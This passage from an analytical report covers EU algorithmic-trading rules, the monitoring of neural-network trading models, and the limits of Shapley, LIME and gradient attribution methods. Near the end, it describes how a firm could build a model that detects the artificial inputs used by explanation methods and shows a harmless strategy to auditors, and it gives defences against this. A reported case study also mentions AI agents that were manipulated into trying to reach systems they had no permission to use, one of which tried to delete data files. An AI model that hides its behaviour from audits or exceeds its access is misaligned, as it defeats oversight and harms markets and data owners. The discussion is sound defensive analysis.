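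Article 6 requires the firm to check that the system reads each venue's data correctly and that its orders interact with the venue's matching software as expected. Article 7 requires the firm to test the network's behaviour in an environment separate from live trading. This protects the market, but if the firm tests the network on last month's prices, the network's orders cannot change those prices, so the firm cannot see how the network responds to its own effect on the market.

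Most of Article 5 does not apply to algorithms that only make investment decisions. The Amsterdam firm's network would qualify for this exemption if it produced a list of orders that traders executed by hand. Because the firm sends the orders automatically, it has to run the tests.

A person chosen by senior management then authorises the launch, again under Article 5. Before the launch, Article 8 requires the firm to limit the number of instruments the network trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and the number of venues it uses. According to the regulation's preamble, these limits should be cautious and the firm should monitor a newly launched algorithm more intensively. The firm might start with the shares of 20 companies, two venues and a maximum position of €5 million. Setting these limits is probably the most useful step before launching a model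 that nobody can interpret, because they cap the damage from problems the tests missed.

### While the network trades

Article 16 requires both the trader in charge and an independent risk function to monitor the network throughout the hours it sends orders. Their systems must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that caused it. Trading venues have the same limit for their own alerts, according to their technical standard on EUR-Lex.

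The law is much less precise about the response to an alert, requiring only that staff act "as soon as possible". Citigroup's alerts arrived within seconds but its staff did not act on them, so a firm can meet the deadline for alerts and still fail to stop anything. Article 16 also requires that supervisors and venues be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. This helps when a venue notices a fault first, as an exchange did with Citigroup's duplicate orders in 2021.

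Article 12 requires a kill switch that works immediately on every venue the firm uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, the firm could stop the network only by cancelling everyone's orders, which staff would hesitate to do.

Cancelling orders does not stop the network from sending more, so Article 14 requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm without creating disorderly trading, and for managing its remaining orders and positions. Managing the positions is awkward with a machine-learning model, because the network might hold positions in all 20 shares that only its own forecasts justify. Once it is off, a person has to decide how quickly to sell them.

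Two further articles cover what the network has already done. Article 17 requires the firm to compare its own logs with information from venues and brokers, in real time if they supply it that way. A check like this might have shown Knight's staff much sooner where their unwanted positions came from. Article 13 requires the firm to run automated surveillance for market manipulation, with alerts ready by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if the process is partly manual. The firm must review the surveillance system every year, including how many false alarms it raises and how many real cases it misses.

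Article 13 also requires the surveillance system to be able to "replay" orders and transactions. This means playing back the sequence of messages so that an investigator can see what the network sent and when, not running the network again on its recorded inputs. A firm can therefore comply fully with Article 13 without being able to reproduce any of the network's decisions.

### Every year and after every change

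Article 9 of RTS 6 requires the firm's risk managers to review its algorithms and controls every year and write a validation report. Internal auditors, if the firm has them, check the report, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix the deficiencies identified in the report. ESMA expects the firm to state whether it complies with each article of RTS 6. ESMA also wants supervisors to check how the review deals with AI.

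The annual review includes the stress tests in Article 10. If a firm's busiest day in the past six months had 3 million messages, it must test its systems with 6 million. It must also test at twice its highest trading volume, although ESMA accepts that this is harder to simulate and asks only for reasonable assurance. Because these tests measure only capacity, a network could process all 6 million messages on time and still make bad decisions, so the firm also needs to test it on unusual prices.

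Article 11 requires a review before any material change to the live system, and Article 5 requires a record of when the firm made the change, who made it, who approved it and what it was. This record would have helped at Knight, where a technician missed one server and nobody checked. But for a neural network, a record such as "retrained on data to 30 June" describes the change without showing how it affected the model's behaviour. Article 5 does not require the firm to keep a copy of the earlier version.

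### Two codes on every order

Suppose the network decides to buy 10,000 shares and the execution algorithm sends 40 child orders. Under European rules, each child order carries two codes, one for the algorithm that made the investment decision and one for the algorithm that executed the order.

The codes appear in several sets of records. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) lets venues decide how to store their order records but prescribes the contents. In the British version published by the FCA (2019), these include the firm that sent the order, the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and the person or algorithm responsible for execution. Firms must also report completed trades to their supervisor. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) requires these reports to identify the person or algorithm that chose the venue and the other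 conditions of execution, since that choice may amount to market abuse. The preamble, as reproduced by Lexaris, applies the same reasoning to investment decisions and calls for "unique, robust and consistent identifiers".

One of the 40 orders might leave this record:

| Field | Example | What the supervisor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Investment decision within firm | NNFORECAST07 | The neural network chose to buy |
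| Execution within firm | SLICER02 | The execution algorithm chose the venue and timing |
| Time | 10:14:03.217415 | When the order arrived, to the microsecond |

If the 40 orders disrupt the market, the supervisor can collect all orders marked NNFORECAST07 from every venue, including those from earlier days, and see whether the network has behaved this way before. It can also look at other orders from the execution algorithm, SLICER02. If SLICER02 caused similar trouble when it carried out human traders' decisions, the network is probably not the cause. American investigators cannot make these checks from the Consolidated Audit Trail.

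The codes have gaps, though. In the format that Better Regulation publishes, the decision field holds either a code of up to 50 characters for an algorithm or a national identity number for a person, and it stays blank if nobody inside the firm made the decision. So when a broker executes a client's order, the supervisor has to ask the client whether a model made the decision. Each field also holds only one code. If a language model scores the news, a second model predicts the price and a third decides what to buy, only the one with primary responsibility appears. If a code stays the same through 50 rounds of retraining, it identifies the network but not the version, which the supervisor has to find by matching the time of the order against the firm's change records.

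That match, like any sequence of events across firms, depends on accurate clocks. The original clock standard under MiFID II, Regulation 2017/574, allowed high-frequency traders' clocks to differ from official time by at most 100 microseconds, and those of most other algorithmic traders by at most one millisecond. The clocks of two high-frequency firms could therefore differ from each other by up to 200 microseconds, compared with a tenth of a second for two American brokers. If one high-frequency firm sends an order 500 microseconds before another, a European supervisor can tell from the firms' own records which acted first. If both orders go to the same venue, the supervisor can use the venue's timestamps instead.

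European firms must also record the exact time they decided to deal and the trader or algorithm responsible. Comparing that time with the order's arrival time can help show whether a delay occurred in the firm's systems or on the way to the venue. None of these records contains the prices and other inputs the algorithm used. A supervisor can identify the algorithm from the recorded codes, but the firm then has to explain the decision.

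### From "general understanding" to a duty to explain

In its February 2026 briefing, ESMA says that firms must be able to explain adequately how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. ESMA derives this duty from Article 2 of RTS 6, which requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms operate and to stay in continuous contact with people who know the technical details.

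The conclusion goes further than the article. A compliance officer can have a general understanding of the Amsterdam network by knowing what data it uses, what it is meant to maximise, how it behaved in tests and what limits apply to it. The officer could have this global explanation without knowing why the network bought a particular share at 10:14, and Article 2 does not clearly require anyone to know that. ESMA does not say whether an adequate explanation has to cover single decisions, or how a supervisor should judge one.

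The briefing is also non-binding, and firms do not have to justify departing from it. It will still have some influence, because it encourages national supervisors to use it when they authorise and inspect firms. A firm that cannot explain its network would be unwise to rely on the briefing being non-binding, but it could reasonably argue that a global explanation is enough.

The EU's AI Act adds little here. Its strictest duties apply to uses it classes as high-risk, which do not currently include algorithmic trading, although the list is reviewed annually. An AI system that deals directly with people may have to disclose that it is AI. The Amsterdam network deals only with trading venues, so RTS 6 remains the main constraint on it.

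ESMA is more specific about retraining. RTS 6 requires new tests after a substantial update, and in its briefing ESMA lists retraining among the changes after which it would be good practice to consider new tests. The list also includes a new data feed, a new market and a change to the kill switch.

The small recalibrations that ESMA warns about can add up. Suppose the firm retrains the network every week and compares it with the previous week's version on a fixed set of test cases, in each of which the network must either buy or sell. The firm runs the full tests only if more than 5% of the decisions have changed. If a random 2% change each week, the firm never runs the full tests. Yet after 26 weeks, about a third of the decisions differ from those of the version the firm originally approved. (The figure is less than 26 × 2% = 52% because some decisions change back.) The firm can avoid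 this by comparing each new version with the last one that went through the full tests. In this example, that would trigger the full tests in the third week.

A firm that bought the network from a supplier would still have all of these duties. Article 4 makes the firm fully responsible for software it buys and requires it to have enough knowledge and documentation to comply. ESMA adds that the contract must give the firm enough access to information to demonstrate this to a supervisor, and that the firm should help calibrate the pre-trade controls. If the supplier is outside the EU and not authorised there, the EU firm alone is responsible. Many firms would struggle with this, since most of those in the Bank of England's 2026 survey relied mainly on their suppliers' assurances about safety.

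### What output monitoring can miss

In its review of AI in trading, published the same month, FMSB favours monitoring outputs, with independent controls outside the models, over explanation. It says a complex model's output may not always be traceable to particular inputs. In its view, the risk comes from the task a firm gives a model, so a complex technique used for a minor task may be quite safe.

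The argument has clear strengths. A cap on the network's position works whether or not anyone understands the network, and equally well after retraining. In the Knight case, an automatic limit would have prevented most of the loss without anyone diagnosing the fault. But some of FMSB's own examples show why monitoring outputs is harder than it sounds.

One of them is a reinforcement learning program that treats short-term price movements caused by its own trades as signals. It responds by trading faster, which moves the price further. FMSB recommends comparing forecasts with what happened, but that check can miss this kind of error. Suppose the Amsterdam network predicts that a €20 share will rise by 10 cents and buys heavily. Its purchases push the price up by 8 cents and other trading adds 2 cents. The monitor records a perfect forecast, although the share would have risen by only 2 cents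 without those purchases. The error shows up when the network sells and the price falls back.

A better monitor could catch this. Each day, the firm could pick some shares at random, let the network forecast them but not trade them, and compare its accuracy on those shares with its accuracy on the shares it trades. If the forecasts are good only for the shares it trades, the network is predicting its own effect. This is still output monitoring and requires no explanation of the network, but somebody has to suspect the problem before they can design the test.

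Rare faults are harder to detect. If a fault appears on average once in 500 trading days, there is about a 61% chance that it won't appear in a year of 250 trading days, so a clean year is weak evidence that the network is safe. Examining how the network works might show, for example, that it relies heavily on one data feed, and staff could then test what happens when that feed fails. A missing price that the system had replaced with −1 misled Citigroup's trader, and a network could make the same mistake thousands of times.

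A firm's monitoring also covers only its own outputs. FMSB describes two dealers whose learning programs react to the same event and withdraw their quotes together. Each dealer would see only its own program behaving cautiously and within its limits, much as firms did when they paused their systems during the Flash Crash.

FMSB's position also depends on the controls being separate from the models. It reports that firms do not currently put AI in the control layer, and accepts that doing so could create new risks for the whole market. It concedes that it would be hard to judge whether a firm had properly tested highly autonomous programs.

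### What an explanation can add in time

During an incident, it is sensible to stop the algorithm first and explain it afterwards. An explanation usually comes too late, because unwanted orders pile up while staff look for the cause. It may also be wrong, as it was when Knight's staff removed the new software from the servers where it was working.

Explanations prepared in advance are a partial exception. If monitoring staff already know that the network depends on one feed and see that it has gone stale, they can cut off the feed or pause only the affected shares. This disrupts clients and hedges less than a broader stop would.

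Explanations are more useful when the firm is deciding whether to let the network trade. Before launch, the firm has weeks to find out which inputs matter and whether the network relies on something absurd. The firm faces the same decision after a stop. Under Article 15 of RTS 6, a strategy that trips the limit on repeated execution stays off until a designated person switches it back on. That person needs some reason to believe the fault has gone. Output monitoring provides little evidence of this, because a network that is switched off produces no new trades. Staff can run it in a simulation, but unless they have some idea of the cause, they will not know which conditions to simulate.

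ESMA and FMSB are closer than their statements on explainability suggest. ESMA's briefing has one paragraph on the duty to explain, and about half of it covers pre-trade controls. It also tells firms to consider AI-generated signals when they design those controls, even if a conventional algorithm places the orders. FMSB accepts that an unexplained model makes it harder to show that clients are getting fair prices. Judging by the cases so far, limits on outputs should come first, because they are what stops the losses. But a firm that relies only on these limits has little basis for deciding when a halted model is safe to restart.

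### American, British and international guidance

Outside the EU, much of the relevant guidance comes from banking supervisors and concerns model risk, the risk of losses from models that are wrong or misused. In the United States, the April 2026 guidance, SR 26-2, excludes generative and agentic AI. That would exclude a trading agent built on a language model, but not a bank's neural network for forecasting prices. The Market Access Rule partly fills this gap for orders in US shares, because it applies to a broker's orders whatever produced them. The controls it requires can block an agent's orders, but the rule does not require anyone to validate the agent.

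Britain's equivalent for banks is the Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23, a set of principles for both AI and conventional models. The Bank of England discussed it with banks and insurers at three roundtables in late 2025. Several participants called SS1/23 pragmatic, and most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. But participants also said that validation would have to change as generative and agentic systems spread. They thought the traditional emphasis on understanding how a model turns inputs into outputs was untenable for increasingly complex models, and several wanted more weight on testing, monitoring and guardrails.

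This is close to FMSB's position, and it also comes from firms that would have to do the explaining. The roundtables do show that the difficulty extends well beyond trading desks. Participants also noted that cautious risk departments may be delaying the use of AI, but disagreed about whether this caution was excessive.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, has made the most developed attempt to combine the two approaches. The June consultation draft of its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes explainability as a way to hold someone accountable, judge whether a model is sound and comply with the law, and "not an end in itself". How much explainability a firm needs therefore depends on the use. The draft accepts limited explainability in some fraud detection, where an opaque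 model may be much more accurate, and suggests asking for more in lending decisions.

For a particular model, the draft offers firms a sequence of choices:

1. Use a more explainable model if it performs about as well.
2. Otherwise, apply explanation methods to the finished model, preferably more than one, because each has its own assumptions and can mislead when inputs are correlated.
3. Where the model remains hard to explain, add compensating controls, such as narrower permitted uses, stress tests, closer human scrutiny or a rival model for comparison.
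4. If the remaining risk is still too high, use a simpler model, even one that performs worse.

For the Amsterdam firm, this would mean lower position limits for the network than for a rule-based strategy that staff understand. That seems the right way to settle much of the dispute, because it gives the firm a reason to make the network less opaque. But each firm decides for itself how much risk is too high, which weakens the approach. For agents, the FSB draft suggests logging intermediate steps and calls to other software as well as the final output.

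Supervisors may eventually be able to check some of this themselves. The FSB describes Project Noor, in which the Bank for International Settlements is working on a prototype with authorities in Hong Kong, Britain and Saudi Arabia. The prototype would let supervisors use their own explanation methods to examine banks' AI models.

The final version came out on 15 October 2026. According to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026), it contains 12 voluntary practices, with additions on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. The practice on explainability still favours explainable models where appropriate and extra controls where transparency is limited. In one case study, a large life insurer's tests showed that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to enter systems the agents had no permission to use, and one agent tried to delete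 data files.

In a trading example from the FSB's June draft, a large international bank built a machine-learning model that it expected to outperform its existing non-AI model. In tests, the new model did not consistently do better on stability or other measures, and its training data did not represent the data it would be used on. Its complexity also made it harder to assess. The bank postponed the launch and kept the old model.

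## Explaining a neural network's trades by scoring its inputs

Unlike that bank, some trading firms run deep neural networks in live markets. In *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, Borch and Min (2022) studied how one of these firms tried to explain the predictions it traded on. Tung's summary in *Comprehending machine learning explainability* describes it as a high-frequency trading firm.

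Borch and Min describe the firm's search for explanations as an interaction between people and machine. It was partly anthropomorphic (people thought about the machine in human terms) and partly technomorphic (they thought about people in machine terms). They compare the relationship to companionship between species. A dog's owner can often predict what the dog will do without knowing anything about its brain. Hall, in *Monsters in the deep?*, a 2024 Bank of England speech, similarly argued that people are predictable when others understand how they react, without anyone having to read their neurons. But such knowledge comes from experience, so it is least reliable in a market unlike any the staff have seen.

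It also leaves out the reason for any particular trade. Borch argues in ScienceNordic's *Stock markets are facing a major challenge* that the right controls are hard to define when even the developers cannot give that reason.

Firms differ in how much opacity they will accept in a model. *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021) draws on interviews with 45 people who used machine learning in finance. A few firms had committed entirely to complex models, but most traders and portfolio managers were uncomfortable with models they could not understand. Senior management at one large British hedge fund refused to trade on a model because nobody could say where its predictions came from, even though it had done well in ten years of historical tests and its developer called it the best they had ever built.

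Sometimes staff can intervene without an explanation of the network's output. Hansen and Borch also describe a neural network that a clearing bank built to spot unusual trading by its clients. The bank settles derivatives trades and lends clients money to hold their positions. If a client that normally trades once a second suddenly makes 10,000 trades in a second, the bank's risk staff phone to ask whether the client has changed its strategy or its algorithm has broken. They do not need to know how the network detected the change, because the client can tell them what happened. A firm whose own network is sending strange orders has no client to ask, so it has to examine the network, usually with a feature attribution method.

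### Dividing a forecast among its inputs

Suppose the Amsterdam firm's network forecasts a share's price change over the next ten minutes from three inputs. Order-book imbalance measures how far offers to buy outweigh offers to sell, the recent return is the price change over the last few minutes, and volatility measures how much the price has been jumping around. The firm scales each input so that 0 is its usual level and 1 is unusually high. The network has learned the following rule, which the firm's staff cannot see:

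Forecast = 8 × imbalance + 3 × return − 4 × imbalance × volatility

The forecast is in basis points, or hundredths of a percent. An excess of buyers predicts a rise, but a smaller one when the market is turbulent. At 10:14 all three inputs equal 1, the forecast is 7, and the firm buys. Staff want to know how much each input contributed.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure each input's contribution to the forecast by changing the inputs from their usual to their actual values one at a time. The forecast starts at 0. Changing the imbalance raises it to 8, changing the return raises it to 11, and changing the volatility lowers it to 7. The contributions depend on the order. Changing the volatility first leaves the forecast at 0, and changing the imbalance next raises it only to 4. The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over every possible order.

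| Order of change | Imbalance | Return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance, return, volatility | 8 | 3 | −4 |
| Imbalance, volatility, return | 8 | 3 | −4 |
| Return, imbalance, volatility | 8 | 3 | −4 |
| Return, volatility, imbalance | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Volatility, imbalance, return | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Volatility, return, imbalance | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 6 | 3 | −2 |

The three scores add up to 7, so they account for the whole gap between this forecast and the usual one. SHAP, a widely used method, is built on this idea.

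With more inputs, it is easier to group the orders. Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(S) be the forecast when only the inputs in a set S have their actual values. The score of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. For the imbalance, that share is 1/3 when nothing comes before it, 1/6 when only the return does, 1/6 when only volatility does, and 1/3 when both do. The imbalance's score is therefore 8/3 + 8/6 + 4/6 + 4/3 = 6, as in the table.

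In this rule, higher volatility only pulls the forecast towards zero. Volatility scores −2 here because buyers outweigh sellers, and it would score +2 if sellers outweighed buyers by the same amount, making the imbalance −1. The score of −2 could therefore be misread as meaning that volatility always lowers the forecast.

In *The end of theory?*, Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) found a similar problem in their 22 interviews with finance professionals. One interviewee described credit models that list "length of employment" as a reason for refusing a loan. Applicants cannot tell whether they have been in the job too long or not long enough, so they end up "imagining what the relationship could be". Svetlova and Arnoldi conclude that attribution methods find correlations rather than real causal explanations.

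That seems half right for trading models. Changing an input and recording the new forecast is an experiment on the model, so it can show what causes the forecast, but not what causes the price to move or whether an excess of buyers will still predict a rise next month. Staff can supply the missing direction more easily, by moving volatility from low to high while holding the other inputs fixed and plotting the forecast. The line slopes down when there is an excess of buyers and up when there is an excess of sellers, which makes the rule fairly clear.

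LIME and gradient methods are also common. LIME makes many random changes to the inputs around one decision, records the network's outputs, and fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to them. Gradient methods use the network's own equations to calculate how quickly the forecast changes as each input changes. At 10:14 the gradients are 4 for imbalance, 3 for return and −4 for volatility, and LIME would give nearly the same numbers if its changes were small. Integrated gradients refines this method by averaging the gradients along a straight path from the usual inputs to the actual ones and multiplying each average by the change in that input. Here it gives 6, 3 and −2, the same as the Shapley values, although the two methods do not always agree. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, Guan and Liu (2021) used integrated gradients to relate the returns of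 portfolio programs to their inputs, with a linear model fitted in hindsight as the reference.

### Two copies of the same price

In the example, the method replaced an input's actual value with its usual value whenever it treated that input as unknown. When inputs move together, as market data tend to, the scores depend heavily on how the method chooses the replacement values.

Suppose two data feeds, x1 and x2, always send a network the same price change. The network's forecast equals x1 and ignores x2. Both feeds now read 8, and each averages 0. The interventional version of the Shapley method replaces the unknown inputs with values drawn from past data, regardless of the known inputs. The conditional version uses only values that occur together with the known inputs.

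| Known inputs | Interventional forecast | Conditional forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 8 | 8 |
| x2 | 0 | 8 |
| Both | 8 | 8 |
| **Score of x1** | 8 | 4 |
| **Score of x2** | 0 | 4 |

The versions differ in the third row. In the conditional version, x1 is also 8 when x2 is 8, so the expected forecast is 8 even though the network never uses x2.

The interventional scores measure how the forecast would change if one input changed and the others stayed the same. Monitoring staff need this version when they suspect a faulty feed. The network will trade on a stale price if the first feed freezes, but it will be unaffected if the second does. The conditional scores would wrongly suggest that both feeds matter equally.

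The conditional scores measure how much knowing one input tells someone about the forecast. They could help a supervisor who suspects that a dealer's network is exploiting clients' confidential orders. The dealer may have removed those orders from the inputs but left in its own inventory, which closely tracks them. If the supervisor adds the client orders to the analysis as an extra variable, the interventional version gives them a score of zero because the network never receives them. The conditional version gives them a nonzero score, which reveals that information about the orders still reaches the network through the inventory.

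Both versions need to be used with care. The interventional version tests the network on combinations that never occur, such as 8 on one feed and 0 on the other. The network has not been trained on such cases, so its outputs may be arbitrary. Two networks that behave identically in every real market can also get different interventional scores. A network that uses only x1 gets 8 and 0, while one that averages the two feeds gets 4 and 4. The conditional version gives both networks 4 and 4, but it requires estimating how all the inputs move together, which is a hard statistical problem. A simpler remedy is to treat near-copies as one input and score them as a group, which gives 8 in every case.

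### Which prices moved a portfolio

*Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning* (de-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca, 2025) reports the most detailed recent experiment on a trading program, though near-duplicate inputs complicate it. The researchers trained a reinforcement learning program on data from 2015 and 2016 to divide money between cash and shares in Apple, Adobe, Alibaba, Sony and Visa, then tested it on data from 2017. Its 20 inputs were the daily opening, highest, lowest and closing prices of each share. The training method, proximal policy optimisation, changes the program's behaviour in small steps so that a few unusual results cannot alter it drastically.

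The researchers saved the inputs to the program's neural network and the portfolio weights it produced, then fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the weights from the inputs. They calculated Shapley values for the forest, not for the network itself. The forest is a surrogate, a second model that stands in for the first, so its scores describe the program only to the extent that the two behave alike.

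Apple's closing price ranked as the most important input, Adobe's opening price second and Adobe's highest price last. The researchers took this to mean that the program relied heavily on early trading in Adobe and little on its daily extremes. But a large company's opening and highest prices on a given day are usually within a percent or two of each other. When several inputs are nearly identical, a forest can rely on one and barely use the rest without losing much accuracy, so the ranking probably reflects the forest's use of the inputs more than the program's.

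The program's decisions were also fairly cautious. An equal split across six assets would put 16.7% in each, and in the paper's LIME example, the largest weight the program gave Apple was 21%. For that decision, the paper lists contributions of 1.02 from Visa's highest price the day before and 0.96 from Alibaba's closing price, with no significant negative contributions. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a weight of 0.21 and look more like the scaled prices themselves.

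The scaling also put information about future prices into the inputs. The researchers divided each share's prices by its closing price on the last day of the data, which was also the end of the test. A scaled price of 0.8 therefore reveals that the share will be 25% higher by that day. Attribution scores would not have exposed this, because Apple's closing price would have scored as important whether the program was using a trend or the leaked information.

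To check stability, de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues repeated the calculation 50 times with different random seeds, and the variance of the scores stayed below 10⁻⁷. Chance in the fitting of the forest therefore had little effect, but the scores could still be wrong, since a badly chosen surrogate can give the same wrong answer 50 times. They report no test of the scores against the program itself. They could easily have raised Apple's closing price by 1%, fed the altered inputs to the program, and compared the change in its portfolio with the change after the same adjustment to Adobe's highest price. They criticise Guan and Liu's approach on the grounds that a linear model explains a network only if it approximates the network well, but the same condition applies to their own forest.

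The paper also describes a hypothetical investor who is puzzled that Alibaba's opening price raised Apple's weight. The investor remembers good news about Alibaba that day, decides it must have lifted the whole sector, and trusts the model more as a result. The researchers present this as a benefit, but the investor's reasoning looks more like the guesswork that Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewee described, because the score contains no evidence for the investor's explanation.

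Attributions are easier to check when researchers know the right answer. KeAi's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* describes a study that used Shapley values to compare neural networks for calibrating the Heston model, a set of equations for pricing options. Fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, were more accurate and interpretable than convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition. Researchers can judge whether a network relies on the inputs that ought to matter because the Heston equations are known, but there are no comparable equations for how a share price will move over the next ten minutes.

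### Using the scores while the network trades

Exact Shapley values require a forecast for every combination of known and unknown inputs. Each added input doubles the number of combinations, from eight with three inputs to 1,048,576 (2²⁰) with 20. If a network takes 10 microseconds to make a forecast, scoring one decision with 20 inputs takes about ten seconds, or about 17 minutes if the method averages over 100 stand-ins for each combination. European rules allow five seconds for an alert. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025), in *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, note that the computation needed for exact values can conflict with the time limits in trading and fraud detection.

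The calculation is much faster if the program averages the contributions over a random sample of orders instead of going through every order. In the three-input example, volatility contributes −4 in half of the orders and 0 in the other half. With 100 random orders, the estimate will usually fall within 0.4 of the true score of −2, and with 400 orders within 0.2. For 20 inputs, 100 orders take about 2,000 forecasts, or 20 milliseconds with one stand-in per input. Gradients are also fast, and de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues recommend LIME where speed matters. Models built from decision trees have quick exact algorithms.

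So a firm can probably calculate approximate scores in time, but there would be too many for people to keep up with. Twenty scores for each of thousands of decisions would be even more to read than the 711 lines that Citigroup's trader overrode. A more plausible live use is an automatic alarm that goes off when the pattern of scores changes.

*Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (Baviskar, 2025) tested this idea on consumer loans, so its evidence about trading is indirect. Baviskar trained one model on loans from calm markets and another on loans from volatile ones, then attacked both with small, deliberate changes to the inputs. An index measured how similar the explanations were before and after the attack, with 1 meaning identical. It averaged two statistical comparisons of the Shapley values and a language model's rating of how well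 the explanations matched. An index below 0.75 would trigger closer monitoring.

| | Calm markets | Volatile markets |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the attack | 99.85% | 99.70% |
| Accuracy after the attack | 59.40% | 61.55% |
| Similarity of explanations | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Alarm | No | Yes |

Baviskar's results do not support the paper's suggestion that explanations may shift before performance fails and so serve as an early warning. In calm markets, the model lost 40 percentage points of accuracy while the index stayed well above the alarm level. Baviskar points instead to the models' ability to rank risky loans above safe ones, which fell much less. But the experiment used only one strength of attack, so it could not show whether explanations or performance changed first.

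There are other reasons for caution. Before the attack, both models ranked the loans perfectly, which no lender achieves in practice, so the inputs probably revealed the outcome. The index also compares an attacked loan with its clean original, but a trading firm would have no clean copy of a corrupted price. Baviskar calls the results on explanations exploratory.

A firm could instead compare today's scores with those from normal days and raise an alarm if they differ. If the model has not changed, its scores depend only on its inputs, so the alarm cannot detect anything that is not in the input data. But it does weight each input by how much the model relies on it. A network with 200 inputs will have a few unusual values most mornings, and the alarm would ignore those that hardly affect its trades, which could reduce false halts.

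Retraining complicates the comparison because a new version may switch from one price feed to an identical one, which would completely change the interventional scores without changing the trades. Scoring nearly identical inputs as a group would avoid that false alarm. Given the limited evidence, a shift in scores seems a reasonable trigger for lowering a position limit or calling the model's owner, but a poor trigger for a kill switch.

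### Using the scores in an audit

An investigator with several weeks has time for exact calculations or very large samples, but another investigator may get different scores for the same trade.

The choice of "usual" inputs alone can change the scores. The earlier example compared the 10:14 decision with a market in which volatility was 0. If the firm instead took its usual values from a turbulent month, in which volatility was typically 1, volatility at 10:14 would match its usual value and score 0. The imbalance would score 4 instead of 6, even though the model, trade and method were the same. To reproduce a score, an investigator therefore needs the model version, the recorded inputs, the data behind the usual values, the version of the method, and the random seed if the method used sampling.

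The methods also rank the inputs differently. At 10:14, volatility has the smallest Shapley value of the three inputs, but its gradient ties with the imbalance's for the largest. Both results are correct, because the Shapley values divide up the gap between this forecast and the usual one, while the gradients show how the forecast would change if an input moved slightly from its current value. *No silver bullet for AI explainability*, an article on the trade news site Risk.net, goes further than the FSB's draft and advises using all the methods. That is sensible during development, but after an incident it gives a firm several answers to choose from. A firm that wanted to show it had taken volatility into account could present the gradients and leave out the Shapley values. Supervisors could prevent this by having firms name their method and stand-in data before a model goes live, and by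 asking for the results of any other methods as well.

A firm could also build a model to mislead the explanation method. LIME and interventional Shapley values test a model on artificial inputs, many of which are easy to recognise. For example, an input may combine a share's opening price with the high from another day, and the high may be below the opening price, which is impossible within a single day. The firm could hide a check for such inputs in its model, so that the model runs a harmless strategy based on the price-to-earnings ratio when the inputs look artificial, and a strategy that pushes up closing prices when they look real. Most of the method's tests would trigger the harmless strategy, so the scores would make the price-to-earnings ratio look important even though every real order came from the other strategy.

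An auditor can defend against this by testing the model only on recorded market data and small, realistic changes to it. The conditional version is harder to fool for the same reason. The auditor can also replay the recorded inputs and compare the results with the orders in the venue's log to confirm that the firm handed over the model it used. Inspecting the network's internal activity might also reveal the switch. Supervisors should not assume that a firm under investigation has done this, but if it has, they have little protection when they rely on attributions the firm supplied.

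Even accurate scores need careful interpretation. Some firms now use language models to turn the scores into prose, which is another step that can misrepresent the trading model. Evite and colleagues warn that these explanations may be plausible without being faithful to the trading model's logic.

Attribution could still help with the kind of question SEBI faced in India. Suppose a learning program buys bank shares and sells index options on the same morning. If the gap between share and option prices has a high score for the share purchases, that supports arbitrage as the explanation. If the gap scores close to zero and the size of the program's options position scores highly, the investigator has a reason to look for manipulation. A hedge would also depend on the options position, so the investigator would need to check whether the purchases reduced the program's exposure. The scores could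 narrow down what to ask the firm, though they would not settle the matter.

### Models simple enough to read

A firm can avoid many of these problems by using a model that people can read directly, such as a short equation, a small decision tree or a list of rules. If the Amsterdam firm had fitted the three-input equation itself, its staff could have seen that volatility only weakens the effect of the imbalance, and worked out what the model would do in conditions that had never occurred. A quant at a US hedge fund told Hansen and Borch that linear regression would always be around because it is intuitive, whereas nobody can keep track of a neural network with ten or more layers.

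The main objection to simple models is that they predict less accurately, though researchers dispute by how much. In an article from the CFA Institute, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate transparent model a "false dichotomy". Her team entered an interpretable model in the 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, a contest meant for black-box models. According to the article, deep learning may be essential for problems such as predicting how proteins fold, but stock selection is probably not one of them. Evite and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dessain, Bentaleb and Vinas in which some readable financial models achieved excellent risk and return at a relatively low "cost of explainability".

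The British hedge fund's rejected model, the best its developers had built, is evidence for the other side. But this is one developer's recollection of a test on historical data, and such tests make flexible models look better than they are. Overfitting, in which a model mistakes chance patterns in past data for real ones, came up in 12 of Hansen and Borch's 45 interviews. If a firm tries 200 worthless strategies on ten years of data, the best will typically show an annual Sharpe ratio (return relative to how much the return varies) of nearly 0.9, which many investors would be happy to have. A flexible network in effect tries many more patterns than a short equation does.

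The cost of choosing a readable model is therefore best measured on data that neither model has used. The firm could run both for six months, with only the readable one placing orders, and compare their forecasts after trading costs. If the network does no better, as at the bank in the FSB's example, the firm has no reason to accept a model that is harder to understand. If the network does better, the firm knows roughly how much it would give up by choosing the readable model, and can compare that with the cost of testing, monitoring and limiting the network. This comparison probably favours the network slightly, because forecasts alone would not show how the network's own orders affect prices.

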